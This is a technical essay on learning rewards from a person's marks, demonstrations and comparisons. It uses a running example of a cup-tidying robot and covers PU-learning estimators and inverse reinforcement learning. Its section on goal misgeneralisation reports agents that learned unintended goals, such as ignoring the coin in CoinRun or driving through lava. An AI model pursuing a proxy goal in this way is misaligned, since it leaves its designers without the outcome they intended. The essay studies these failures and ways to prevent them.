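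Some sets of goals are learnable only with random choices of this kind. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a set of goals for which the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove that a learner without randomness exists. This example requires an extraordinarily large set of possible outcomes. When the set of outcomes is countable, as the set of all digital photographs is, the paper gives an ordinary combinatorial test for whether a learner without randomness exists.

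### How the owner chose her examples

Gold allowed the examples to come in any order, so his learner cannot use the absence of an example as evidence. A learner that knows how the owner chose the examples can do better.

Suppose three marks all fall on cupboard states. The robot needs to know whether the dishwasher would also be acceptable. If the owner picked the three at random from all the states she was happy with, each pick had a 1 in 200 chance of landing on a given cupboard state if she likes only the cupboard, and a 1 in 500 chance if she likes every dishwasher state too. The marks therefore favour "cupboard" over "cupboard or dishwasher" by a factor of

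(500/200)³ ≈ 15.6.

But perhaps she was at home for three runs and judged each one as it finished. The robot put the cups in the cupboard all three times, and she approved. She would have approved under either goal, and her wishes did not affect where the robot put the cups, so the factor is 1 and would still be 1 after 80 such runs.

Psychologists call these two cases strong and weak sampling. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, credit Tenenbaum and Griffiths with introducing the strong version in 2001. Its consequence is the size principle, by which examples favour the smaller of two goals that both fit them. If P(h) is the probability of a goal before the examples and |h| is the number of outcomes it accepts, then after n examples the odds between two fitting goals are

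P(h₁)/P(h₂) · (|h₂|/|h₁|)ⁿ.

A designer who at first considers "cupboard or dishwasher" 20 times as likely as "cupboard" would still lean towards the broader goal after three marks. After five, she would favour "cupboard" by about 5 to 1.

Under random labelling, the marked states in a log are a fair sample of the good states, so the size principle applies. The log also gives the sizes of the two goals, here 200 and 500. Adding the bin to a goal does not change its size, because no logged state ended there, so we still can't tell from the marks whether the bin is acceptable.

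Staged photographs might provide evidence that the owner's goal excludes the bin. If she arranged each scene herself and used every place she approves of equally often, ten photographs without a bin would favour excluding it by (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. But few people would choose their scenes so evenly. She may have no objection to the windowsill, for example, and never think of photographing it.

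Navarro and colleagues allow for mixed cases with a parameter θ, the probability that an example is strongly sampled. If |X| is the number of all possible outcomes, the probability of an example that fits goal h is

(1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|.

With 1,000 possible states and θ at 0.5, this probability is 0.003 for "cupboard" and 0.0015 for "cupboard or dishwasher". Three marks then favour "cupboard" by a factor of 8 instead of 15.6. Navarro and colleagues argue that such caution makes sense because real examples often repeat one another. For example, twenty photographs of the same cupboard on the same evening provide much less evidence than twenty independent examples.

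In their experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed a mixture of the two kinds of sampling, but the mixture varied widely from person to person. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when told that the sampling was strong, though not consistently. These experiments concern how people interpret examples. A reward learner needs a correct model of how its owner chooses them, and the marks don't guarantee that she chooses them in the way the learner assumes.

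### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Real learning systems do not weigh every candidate goal in this way. They usually end up with one, which may not be the one their designers intended.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

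The reward was correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, just as "cups put away" and "light off" agree on every state in the modified cup log. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that a correct specification does not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. A reward model trained on marked screenshots of finished levels would face the same ambiguity while learning the reward, so even an agent that pursued that reward perfectly could end up with the wrong goal.

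Another experiment trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training was consistent with either goal.

Two parts of the same agent can learn different goals. In CoinRun, the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, while the network that chooses actions had learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

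Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. But evidence against a wrong goal is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents learned to head for the upper right corner. They kept relying on that location when the cheese could be anywhere in a region around the corner, until the region was quite large. So a network might still learn "no cup in sight" even if the 500 cloth states are enough evidence to rule it out.

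The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes how Gopher, a DeepMind language model, learned from a few examples in its prompt to evaluate expressions and then asked the user redundant questions.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest expected regret instead of maximising their average reward. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. If the coin is away from the right-hand end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most a thousandth of its average reward, which ordinary training may never correct. Minimax training gives the regret in those levels full weight, even though they are rare.

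The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In experiments in simple grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels still learned wrong goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the minimax policy.

The cup owner could not apply this method directly, because calculating regret in an unusual level requires the correct reward there, and her marks do not provide it for the bin. The method makes better use of rare cases that distinguish two goals, but someone still has to supply the cases and their rewards.

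### Keeping several goals and asking which one is meant

Instead of choosing between "cups put away" and "light off", a learner could keep both until somebody tells it which is right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this for classifiers with a method called DivDis. It needs labelled examples, in which the competing features may always agree, and unlabelled examples in which they sometimes don't. It works in three steps:

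1. A single network gives several answers for each example, each from a separate output called a head. Training makes every head fit the labelled examples.
2. On the unlabelled examples, training reduces the mutual information between the heads' answers, so that one head's answer gives little help in predicting another's.
3. A person labels the few examples on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the most accurate head.

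Step 2 aims for independence rather than disagreement because a head and its exact opposite would disagree on every example while relying on the same feature. If the unlabelled pool contains equal numbers of light and dark kitchens, and half of each have the cups put away, then a "cups" head and a "light" head have no mutual information.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the labelled pictures, every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. On the combination of bird and background that each method found hardest, DivDis was right 82.4 per cent of the time, against 34.8 per cent for two networks trained in the ordinary way. In tests with such complete correlations, it did better with 4 labels from the new data than two other methods did with 128. It also reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on tumour images from a hospital not represented in the labelled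 data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best competing method.

Results on photographs of celebrities were weaker. DivDis scored only 55 per cent on the hardest group, whether the researchers tuned it with group labels or for average accuracy. Three competing methods scored between 64 and 81 per cent when the researchers tuned them with group labels, but only 24 to 41 per cent when they tuned for average accuracy.

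The cup owner would have difficulty using DivDis because it learns from examples of both classes and she has marked only successes. She would also need unlabelled kitchens in which only one of the two goals, the light or the cups, is met, and her log has none. If the robot could safely produce such kitchens, one label might be enough to show which goal she meant.

Step 2 could also discard a goal worth keeping. Most kitchens satisfy either both or neither of "cups put away" and "cups put away intact", so heads for these two goals would have high mutual information. Training would push at least one head towards something less closely related, even if the owner cares about the difference between the two goals.

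In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to the coin game. They call it concept extrapolation, which means extending concepts learned in training to new situations. Their agent first trained with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and no reward. Their algorithm compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for moving to the right and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each function and choose the intended one, which takes a single bit of information.

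| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps to the right at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Pursues the reward the person picked | 71.7% |

The last agent seems to have learned the intended goal, because it went back for coins it had passed and the ordinary agent did not. But part of the improvement may come from practice, since the last agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the reward the person had picked, and the ordinary agent did not. The algorithm is also proprietary, and the paper tests it on only one game.

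Averaging the candidate rewards avoids the need to ask, and it works well when one outcome satisfies every candidate. For example, the cup robot could both put the cups away and switch off the light. Averaging is less useful when the goals conflict, because the result then depends on how large each reward happens to be.

A person's answer also helps only if the right goal is among the candidates. Langosco and colleagues found one network that favoured the end wall and another that favoured moving right. If the algorithm had offered those two goals, the person would have had to choose between two pictures in which the agent ignores the coin.

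## From what the designer marked to what the designer meant

People have limited time and information when they choose between pictures or mark kitchens. The cup robot's owner may tap the wrong photograph, miss something the camera did not show, or approve a result without indicating how much she likes it.

Random slips do the least harm, because they leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. If she marks 40 per cent of good states and, by accident, 2 per cent of bad ones, the labelling rate is

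s(x) = 0.4 · y(x) + 0.02 · (1 − y(x)) = 0.02 + 0.38 · y(x).

The designer would mark about ten of the 500 cloth states, but a reward of s(x) at the end of each run would still rank policies correctly, because s(x) is a linear function of y(x).

A partial view is worse because more data do not correct it. Suppose she judges each kitchen from a photograph in which the dishwasher door is shut, and half of the 300 dishwasher states contain a chipped cup. She can't see the chips, so she marks one state in five whether or not it contains a chipped cup. If the robot's sensors record the chips, the log shows the same labelling rate of 0.2 for chipped and intact cups. A learner that assumes random labelling infers that she doesn't mind chips, and a longer log only makes it more confident. The error arises because the learner treats her marks, which were correct for the photographs, as judgements of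 the cups.

If an owner can only mark a state or leave it unmarked, her marks leave out some information about what she wants, even if she sees everything and makes no mistakes. Suppose one owner mainly wants her cups within reach and another mainly wants them washed. Each calls a state good if it is worth at least 5 to her.

| Where the cups end up | Worth to an owner who wants them within reach | Worth to an owner who wants them washed | Good? |
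|---|---|---|---|
| In the cupboard | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| In the dishwasher | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| Under a cloth or on the table | 0 | 0 | No |

If the two owners mark examples in the same way, their logs will be identical. Now suppose the robot can either use the dishwasher, which always works, or try to put the cups in a high cupboard, which works 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves them on the table. If every good state earns a reward of 1, the dishwasher is the better choice, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.7 for the cupboard. That is the right choice for the owner who wants clean cups. But for the owner who wants them within reach, the cupboard attempt is worth 7 on average and the dishwasher only 6.

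Marks on final states also don't record how a task was done, how long it took, or what side effects it had. A run that took three minutes and one that took thirty and woke the baby can both end with the same cups in the same cupboard.

### Two ways to read a demonstration

Suppose the owner shows the robot what to do by carrying the cups past the dishwasher to the cupboard. A learner can treat this as an example of success and label the final state good, or label every state along the way good, as Xu and Denil do. It then has to assume that the demonstration went well, but not that she took the best route, and it infers nothing from her choice to walk past the dishwasher.

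Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that her actions were close to the best available, and looks for a reward that explains them. She could have stopped at the dishwasher but went on to the cupboard, so the cupboard is presumably worth more to her. Demonstrations could therefore distinguish between the two owners in the table, which marks could not.

The usual model allows for some randomness. In maximum-entropy behaviour, a person in state s chooses action a with probability

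π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action, including what it leads to:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[log Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b))],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

Even perfect knowledge of this behaviour does not determine the reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the exact ambiguity, which econometricians Magnac and Thesmar described in 2002. Suppose there are finitely many actions, the rewards are bounded, and γ and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed. Then two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour if and only if there is a bounded function Φ such that, for every state and action,

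r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)].

This change to the reward is called potential-based shaping. It adds Φ(s) to the value of every action in state s, which multiplies all the exponentials in the formula for π by the same number. That number cancels, so the behaviour stays the same. It is harder to prove the other half of the theorem, that no other change leaves behaviour the same.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0 when the cups are on the table and −10 when they are in the cupboard. The two rewards below then produce identical behaviour.

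| Cups are | Action | Reward for where the cups are | Reward for moving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | Leave them | 0 | 0 |
| On the table | Put them away | 0 | 9 |
| In the cupboard | Leave them | 1 | 0 |
| In the cupboard | Take them out | 1 | −9 |

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity more simply by noting that an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. The difference is harmless as long as the kitchen stays the same. But suppose somebody locks the cupboard, so that trying to put the cups away leaves them on the table. The reward for where the cups are is then zero whatever the robot does, while the reward for moving them gives 9 for every attempt, so a robot maximizing the second reward will keep trying to put them away.

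To pick one reward, the designer needs another assumption. If she assumes that only the location of the cups matters, the theorem gives the reward for where the cups are, up to a constant. Econometricians often fix the reward of one action in each state instead. If she sets the reward for leaving the cups alone to 0 in every state, she recovers the reward for moving them. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it can fit any behaviour of this kind. That holds in the original kitchen, but the choice of assumption matters once the cupboard is locked.

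Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn from the data how to separate reward from potential, using a discriminator of the same form as VICE's. According to Kang, this works only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have predictable results, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. Shehab and colleagues let the reward vary over time and choose the reward that changes least often or needs the fewest features. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the analyst rather than the data.

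Assuming that a demonstration is successful or near-optimal can lead to the wrong conclusion about the goal. If the phone rings and the owner leaves the cups on the counter, treating the demonstration as a success implies that the counter is a good place for cups. If she takes a long route because she doesn't know a shorter one, treating the demonstration as near-optimal implies that the long route is desirable in itself.

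She may also still be working out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They first assume only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. In a simple repeated choice, an observer can then do well by assuming that her latest action is the best one. But the observer cannot recover the sizes of the rewards. If an owner settles on the cupboard, for example, the observer cannot tell whether she considers the dishwasher almost as good or worthless.

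The observer can recover the sizes of the rewards if she keeps choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of her estimate of its reward, and her estimates converge on the true rewards fast enough. How often she uses the dishwasher then indicates how much she values it. The observer still has to know how random her choices are and fix the sum of the rewards.

### Preferences or mistakes

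Suppose the owner puts the cups away every evening except Sunday, when she leaves them on the table. She may like them there on Sundays, or she may be too tired to put them away and regret it on Monday. To help her, a robot must distinguish between these two explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that her behaviour alone cannot settle this, even if the robot knows what she would do in every situation. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and contains all the person's skills, biases and lapses. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. For example, three odd pairs explain the owner perfectly:

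| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the owner does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |

A robot that adopted the reward in the top row would have no reason to do anything. The middle reward would make it copy her, including on Sundays, and the last would make it avoid everything she does. This ambiguity is much worse than the ambiguity from shaping, which leaves the best behaviour in the original kitchen unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward that fits her behaviour and under which the robot's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

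When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a pair explains the owner's behaviour, a program can produce that behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so the pair can be hardly any simpler than the behaviour. The odd pairs need only the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the sign of a sensible reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also takes only a few lines, so preferring simple pairs does not distinguish what the owner wants from its exact opposite. Counting the program's running time as well does not help.

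They do not prove the remaining step, that a sensible pair is more complex than the odd ones. They argue that the sensible pair must specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each is, and people disagree about that. Program length also depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. The result applies to languages that can express the necessary conversions briefly.

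The argument may also prove too much. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions, and one could construct an equally odd "law" that produces the observed history whatever the starting conditions. Few people conclude from this that physicists cannot separate laws from starting conditions. One answer is that the odd law makes the same predictions, and these may be all the physicist needs. A designer, however, needs the reward by itself because the robot will act on it.

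Examining how a person makes decisions might help identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites, but we could tell them apart by checking whether her algorithm was assessing the cards or Bob. This works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm represent, which is difficult to determine for a brain.

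Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what a person wants. In the cup log, the rule that an owner never marks a bad state is a normative assumption. Without some such assumption, her 140 marks could equally indicate states she dislikes.

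### Close calls and hidden differences

Comparisons between two outcomes also depend on how carefully people look. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the choice between outcomes A and B as

log(P/(1 − P)) = η + β · Δ,

where P is the probability that the person chooses A. Δ is how much better A would seem after careful thought, and β, which cannot be negative, measures how much of that difference gets through to the choice. The default η is a tendency unrelated to merit, such as picking the picture on the left.

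Suppose the owner chooses the cupboard over the dishwasher 55 per cent of the time, so the left-hand side is about 0.2. She may look carefully and find the cupboard better by 0.2, or the cupboard may be better by 2 but she looks carelessly, with β at 0.1. She may also prefer the dishwasher by 1, with β at 1 and a default that favours the cupboard by 1.2. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits all the observed choice probabilities.

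If the defaults are known, the choices identify only the product β · Δ, just as the marks identify only e(x) · y(x). In both cases, a weak signal may mean that the outcome has little merit or that the person seldom notices its merit. Still, because β cannot be negative, the majority choice in a single comparison shows which outcome is better, unless β is zero. Two labelling rates are less reliable for this, because a more conspicuous outcome can have the higher rate even if it is worse.

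A reward model that combines several comparisons can still get the order wrong. Xing gives an example that also works for cups. Suppose the cupboard is worth 2, the dishwasher 1 and the cloth 0, and there are no defaults.

| Comparison | Share choosing the better outcome | β |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard or dishwasher | 55% | 0.2 |
| Cupboard or cloth | 55% | 0.1 |
| Dishwasher or cloth | 73% | 1 |

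In every comparison, the majority of choices are right. The owner often misses the difference between the cupboard and the cloth, perhaps because both look like a clear table in a photograph. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome one score and sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference between two scores. Fitted to unlimited data with equal numbers of each comparison, it gives the dishwasher about 0.63, the cupboard 0.52 and the cloth 0. The dishwasher scores highest because the owner can so easily see that it is better than the cloth.

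A designer could notice the problem here, because the log-odds for cupboard over dishwasher and dishwasher over cloth add up to 1.2, but the direct comparison of cupboard with cloth gives only 0.2. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers. The inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the signal, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent expected from chance under a single-score model (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Combining votes from different users and questions could also produce the misfit, so the test does not show that attention was the cause.

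In another dataset, people's choices revealed little about the size of a difference. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference.

### What the designer expected to happen

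A designer's limited foresight can be useful evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward does not penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it. But there was no lava where she tested the robot, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she considers lava safe.

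They turn this into a model of how she chooses what to write:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(λ · V).

V is the average true reward the robot earns in the training environment when it follows the written reward, and λ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every possible true reward. The exact calculation is difficult because it must cover every reward she could have written. One approximation computes how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as λ demonstrations by an expert, which is the kind of evidence used in inverse reinforcement learning.

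In the experiments, the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. One robot planned for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards, and it entered lava less often than a second robot that took the written reward literally. It still did so when it had only 50 raw measurements of the terrain and no lava detector, though both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for a target.

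A robot that plans for the worst would also avoid unexpected benefits, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs the candidate rewards to include the true one, or something close to it, and its model of the designer's errors does not account for systematic errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this reasoning to written rewards, but it also applies to marks. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats the written reward as a choice from a set of options. For the cup owner, the options are the sets of states she could have marked. No run ended with the cups in the bin, so her choice is no evidence about whether she wants them there. A cautious robot would avoid the bin, but also a drying rack she would have liked.

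The same reasoning can tell us something about how much she likes each place. Suppose she knows that the robot can reach either place and will settle on the one with the higher labelling rate. Her marks, at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, will send it to the cupboard. This outcome is worth 10 to an owner who wants her cups within reach and 6 to one who wants them washed. Marks that favoured the dishwasher would be worth 6 to the first owner and 10 to the second. With λ at 0.5 and only these two options, the first owner would choose marks that favour the cupboard with probability 0.88, and the second with probability 0.12. The first is therefore about 7.4 times as likely as the second to favour the cupboard, as the log does, although yes/no marks alone could not separate the two.

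That inference holds only if she chose the marks for their effect on the robot. If she marks whatever good states she happens to find, both owners are equally likely to produce these marks, and the factor is 1.

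## Extra information that settles what the marks leave open

So far, every way of separating the success probability from the propensity has relied on an assumption about the owner. A designer can instead collect more information, and sometimes a small amount of the right kind is enough.

### Checking a sample of unmarked outcomes

The most direct remedy is an audit, in which somebody judges a random sample of the unmarked outcomes. Suppose the robot kept a photograph of every final state. The owner looks at 40 of the 120 unmarked cupboard states and 40 of the 240 unmarked dishwasher states. She approves 10 of the cupboard states and 30 of the dishwasher states.

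| Place | Marked good | Estimated good among the unmarked | y(x) | e(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 80 | 10/40 of 120 = 30 | 110/200 = 0.55 | 80/110 = 0.73 |
| Dishwasher | 60 | 30/40 of 240 = 180 | 240/300 = 0.80 | 60/240 = 0.25 |

She is almost three times as likely to mark a good cupboard state as a good dishwasher state. The assumption that she marks good states at random is therefore wrong for this log, and so is the ranking it implied.

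Samples of 40 leave some uncertainty. If q is the share of m audited states that she approves, the estimate is y(x) = s(x) + (1 − s(x)) · q, with a standard error of

(1 − s(x)) · √(q(1 − q)/m).

This gives standard errors of 0.041 for the cupboard and 0.055 for the dishwasher, treating the labelling rates as exact. For the cupboard, the 95 per cent intervals are 0.47 to 0.63 for y(x) and 0.63 to 0.85 for e(x). For the dishwasher, they are 0.69 to 0.91 for y(x) and 0.22 to 0.29 for e(x). The success probabilities differ by 0.25, which is more than three and a half standard errors of the difference. With 10 states from each place, the same gap would be less than two standard errors, and she could not be sure of the ranking. If she also checked 40 cloth states and approved none, up to about 7 per cent of all cloth states could still be good.

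The audit reveals the problem only because it is broken down by place. The table implies 350 good states in total, the same number that random labelling would give if every cupboard state were good. If she had audited the unmarked pile as a whole, she would have found about 24 per cent of it good, as random labelling predicts. Camera images do not come divided into places, so the designer has to choose features that might affect marking and compare images by those, or audit enough images to train a classifier.

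*Positive and Unlabeled Data* mentions a 2021 method that adds a small verified sample, and notes that the resulting data no longer count as positive and unlabelled. An audit removes the ambiguity between y(x) and e(x), but only for outcomes that occurred, so it provides no evidence about cups in the bin. If the photographs don't show the chips, the audit repeats the error in the marks.

### Testing for random labelling without an audit

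No test can detect unequal propensities from positive and unlabelled data alone, so testing the marks themselves, which would take less work, requires a further assumption. For any labelling rate s(x), let c be its highest value and let y(x) = s(x)/c be the probability that x is positive. Labelling each positive with the same probability c then reproduces the log exactly.

The test by Teisseyre and colleagues, described earlier, needs the class prior α. Even with the correct value of 0.35, it detects no problem in the audited kitchen. Its stand-in set of good states has 200 from the cupboard and 150 from the dishwasher, but the true numbers are about 110 and 240. The test fills the set with the unmarked outcomes with the highest labelling rates, and that order is guaranteed to be right only if labelling is random.

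In experiments on seven real datasets, two of the test's four versions kept false alarms within the intended 5 per cent. One of the others wrongly rejected random labelling every time on a banknote dataset. The power of the version that Teisseyre and colleagues recommend varied widely between datasets. When marking depended moderately on a single feature, it detected this 91 per cent of the time on one medical dataset but 24 per cent on another. When marking depended moderately on a combination of features that predicts success, the detection rate was 95 per cent on one dataset, but 6 per cent on a second and 5 per cent on a third, about what false alarms alone would produce. Overestimating α often pushed false alarms above 5 per cent.

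*Positive and Unlabeled Data* proposes another test that does not require α. It uses two ratios. The first compares how common each kind of outcome is among the good outcomes in the pool with how common it is among the marked ones. The second makes the same comparison for the bad outcomes in the pool. The model assumes that the logarithm of each ratio is a linear function of the features. If marking is random, the first ratio equals 1 everywhere, which can be checked against the data. The model does not identify which ratio belongs to the good outcomes, so the designer has to add an assumption such as "less than half of the pool is good". A rejection may mean that marking is not random, or only that the ratios do not have the assumed form.

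### Deciding in advance which outcomes to inspect

A designer who has not yet collected the marks can avoid the problem by choosing at random which runs the owner sees. Suppose an app picks runs at random, records the probability of picking each one, and sends the owner a photograph from each run it picks. If she marks every good state she is shown, the propensity is the probability that the app picked the run. When that probability is 0.5 for every run, labelling is random by design and c is 0.5. The probabilities can also differ between places, as long as none is zero.

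If the app also records which photographs she saw, an inspected state without a mark is a known failure, and the designer has ordinary labelled data. Otherwise she can use an estimator from Bekker and colleagues. Let Mᵢ be 1 if outcome i carries a mark and 0 if not, and let ℓᵢ⁺ and ℓᵢ⁻ be the classifier's losses if the correct verdict is "good" or "bad". The estimated risk over n outcomes is

R̂ = (1/n) · Σ [Mᵢ · (ℓᵢ⁺/eᵢ + (1 − 1/eᵢ) · ℓᵢ⁻) + (1 − Mᵢ) · ℓᵢ⁻].

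Each mark stands for 1/e good outcomes, of which 1/e − 1 have no mark. The formula first counts every unmarked outcome as bad, then uses a negative weight to take the unmarked good ones out again. With e at 0.25, the 60 dishwasher marks count as 60 × 4 = 240 good states. They also count as −180 bad ones, which reduces the 240 unmarked states to 60 bad ones. For a good outcome, the average contribution is

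e · (ℓ⁺/e + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ⁻) + (1 − e) · ℓ⁻ = ℓ⁺,

so the estimator is unbiased when the propensities are correct.

The estimate becomes erratic when the propensities are small. Each good outcome contributes variance proportional to (1 − e)/e, which is 1 at e = 0.5 and 99 at e = 0.01. If the app inspected only one dishwasher run in a hundred, the 240 good states would produce an average of 2.4 marks, each counting as 100 good states. The estimated number of good states would always be a multiple of 100, with a 9 per cent chance of being 0. Bekker and colleagues give an error bound that depends on the number of outcomes but not on e(x). This bound cannot be right for small propensities, because a single mark can change the estimate by about 1/e times as much as the proof allows.

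Wrong propensities cause a bias that more data will not remove. If the designer enters ê instead of e, each good outcome counts on average as e/ê good outcomes. For the dishwasher, entering 0.125 would give an impossible 480 good states out of 300, while entering 0.5 would give 120, so underestimates cause larger errors. Assuming random labelling is a special case of this mistake. Setting ê to 0.4 for both places gives estimates of 200 good cupboard states and 150 good dishwasher states.

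When nobody has recorded the propensities, some methods estimate them. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which cancels any error that affects all the propensities by the same factor. The method still needs α. On handwritten digits with very uneven marking, weighting with estimated propensities raised the accuracy of the non-negative estimator from 87.8 to 92.5 per cent, compared with 92.9 per cent for the true propensities. Gains across methods and datasets were mostly between 1 and 5 per cent, and shrank when some kinds of good outcome had almost no marks.

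But the network that supplies these propensities learns to separate marked outcomes from unmarked ones, so it estimates s(x). This equals e(x) only for outcomes that are always good, such as images of even digits when the task is to find even digits. For the cups, the network would return 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted marks would then represent 200 cupboard states and 300 dishwasher states, the same proportions as in the log, so both places would appear equally good. Using recorded inspection probabilities instead of the network's estimates avoids this problem.

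### Adding known failures

Sometimes the owner can also point to some failures. The designer can then estimate the risk from good and bad examples directly, or from good examples and the pool as before. Any weighted average of the two formulas is also correct. If w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first, then

R = α · P⁺ + w · (1 − α) · N⁻ + (1 − w) · (U⁻ − α · P⁻).

Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, mix the formula that uses only labelled examples with either the formula above or its mirror image, which uses failures and the pool. They show that with unlimited unlabelled data, a suitable mixture almost always has a smaller variance than the labelled-only formula. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) notes that this approach covers only two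 classes and is not straightforward to extend to more.

The gain in precision from mixing the two estimates can be small. The audited kitchen has 140 fairly sampled photographs of good states, 20 fairly sampled failures and unlimited runs. For the rule that accepts only the dishwasher, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.044 using the labelled examples, 0.027 using the photographs and runs, and 0.026 using the best mixture.

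A fair sample of failures is more useful for finding α, which the formula above takes as given. Such a sample reveals f₋(x), the one distribution that was missing, so the mixture equation can be solved for

α = (f(x) − f₋(x))/(f₊(x) − f₋(x)).

In the earlier example where half of the cupboard runs ended with chipped cups, the cupboard held 100 of the 825 failures. The formula gives (0.2 − 100/825)/(4/7 − 100/825) = 0.175, the true share, without assuming irreducibility. The formula can also be used to detect biased marks. In the audited kitchen, using the marks to estimate f₊ gives an α of 0.14 from the cupboard, 0.62 from the dishwasher and 0.35 from the cloth, but α can have only one value. If the designer knows α from another source, they can use the mirror-image formula, which doesn't rely on the biased marks.

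All this requires that the failures be representative. The failures in a random audit of the whole unmarked pile are, because every failure is unmarked, but the ones an owner happens to remember probably aren't. If B⁻ is the average loss on a biased set of failures, using it in place of N⁻ shifts the estimated risk by

w · (1 − α) · (B⁻ − N⁻).

Suppose she certifies only cloth states, because those annoy her most. A rule that accepts every cupboard and dishwasher state makes no mistakes on the certified states, but it wrongly accepts 150 of the 1,000 states in the log. With w at 0.5, its estimated risk is 0.075 instead of 0.15, so the learner becomes too likely to accept the kinds of failure she left out.

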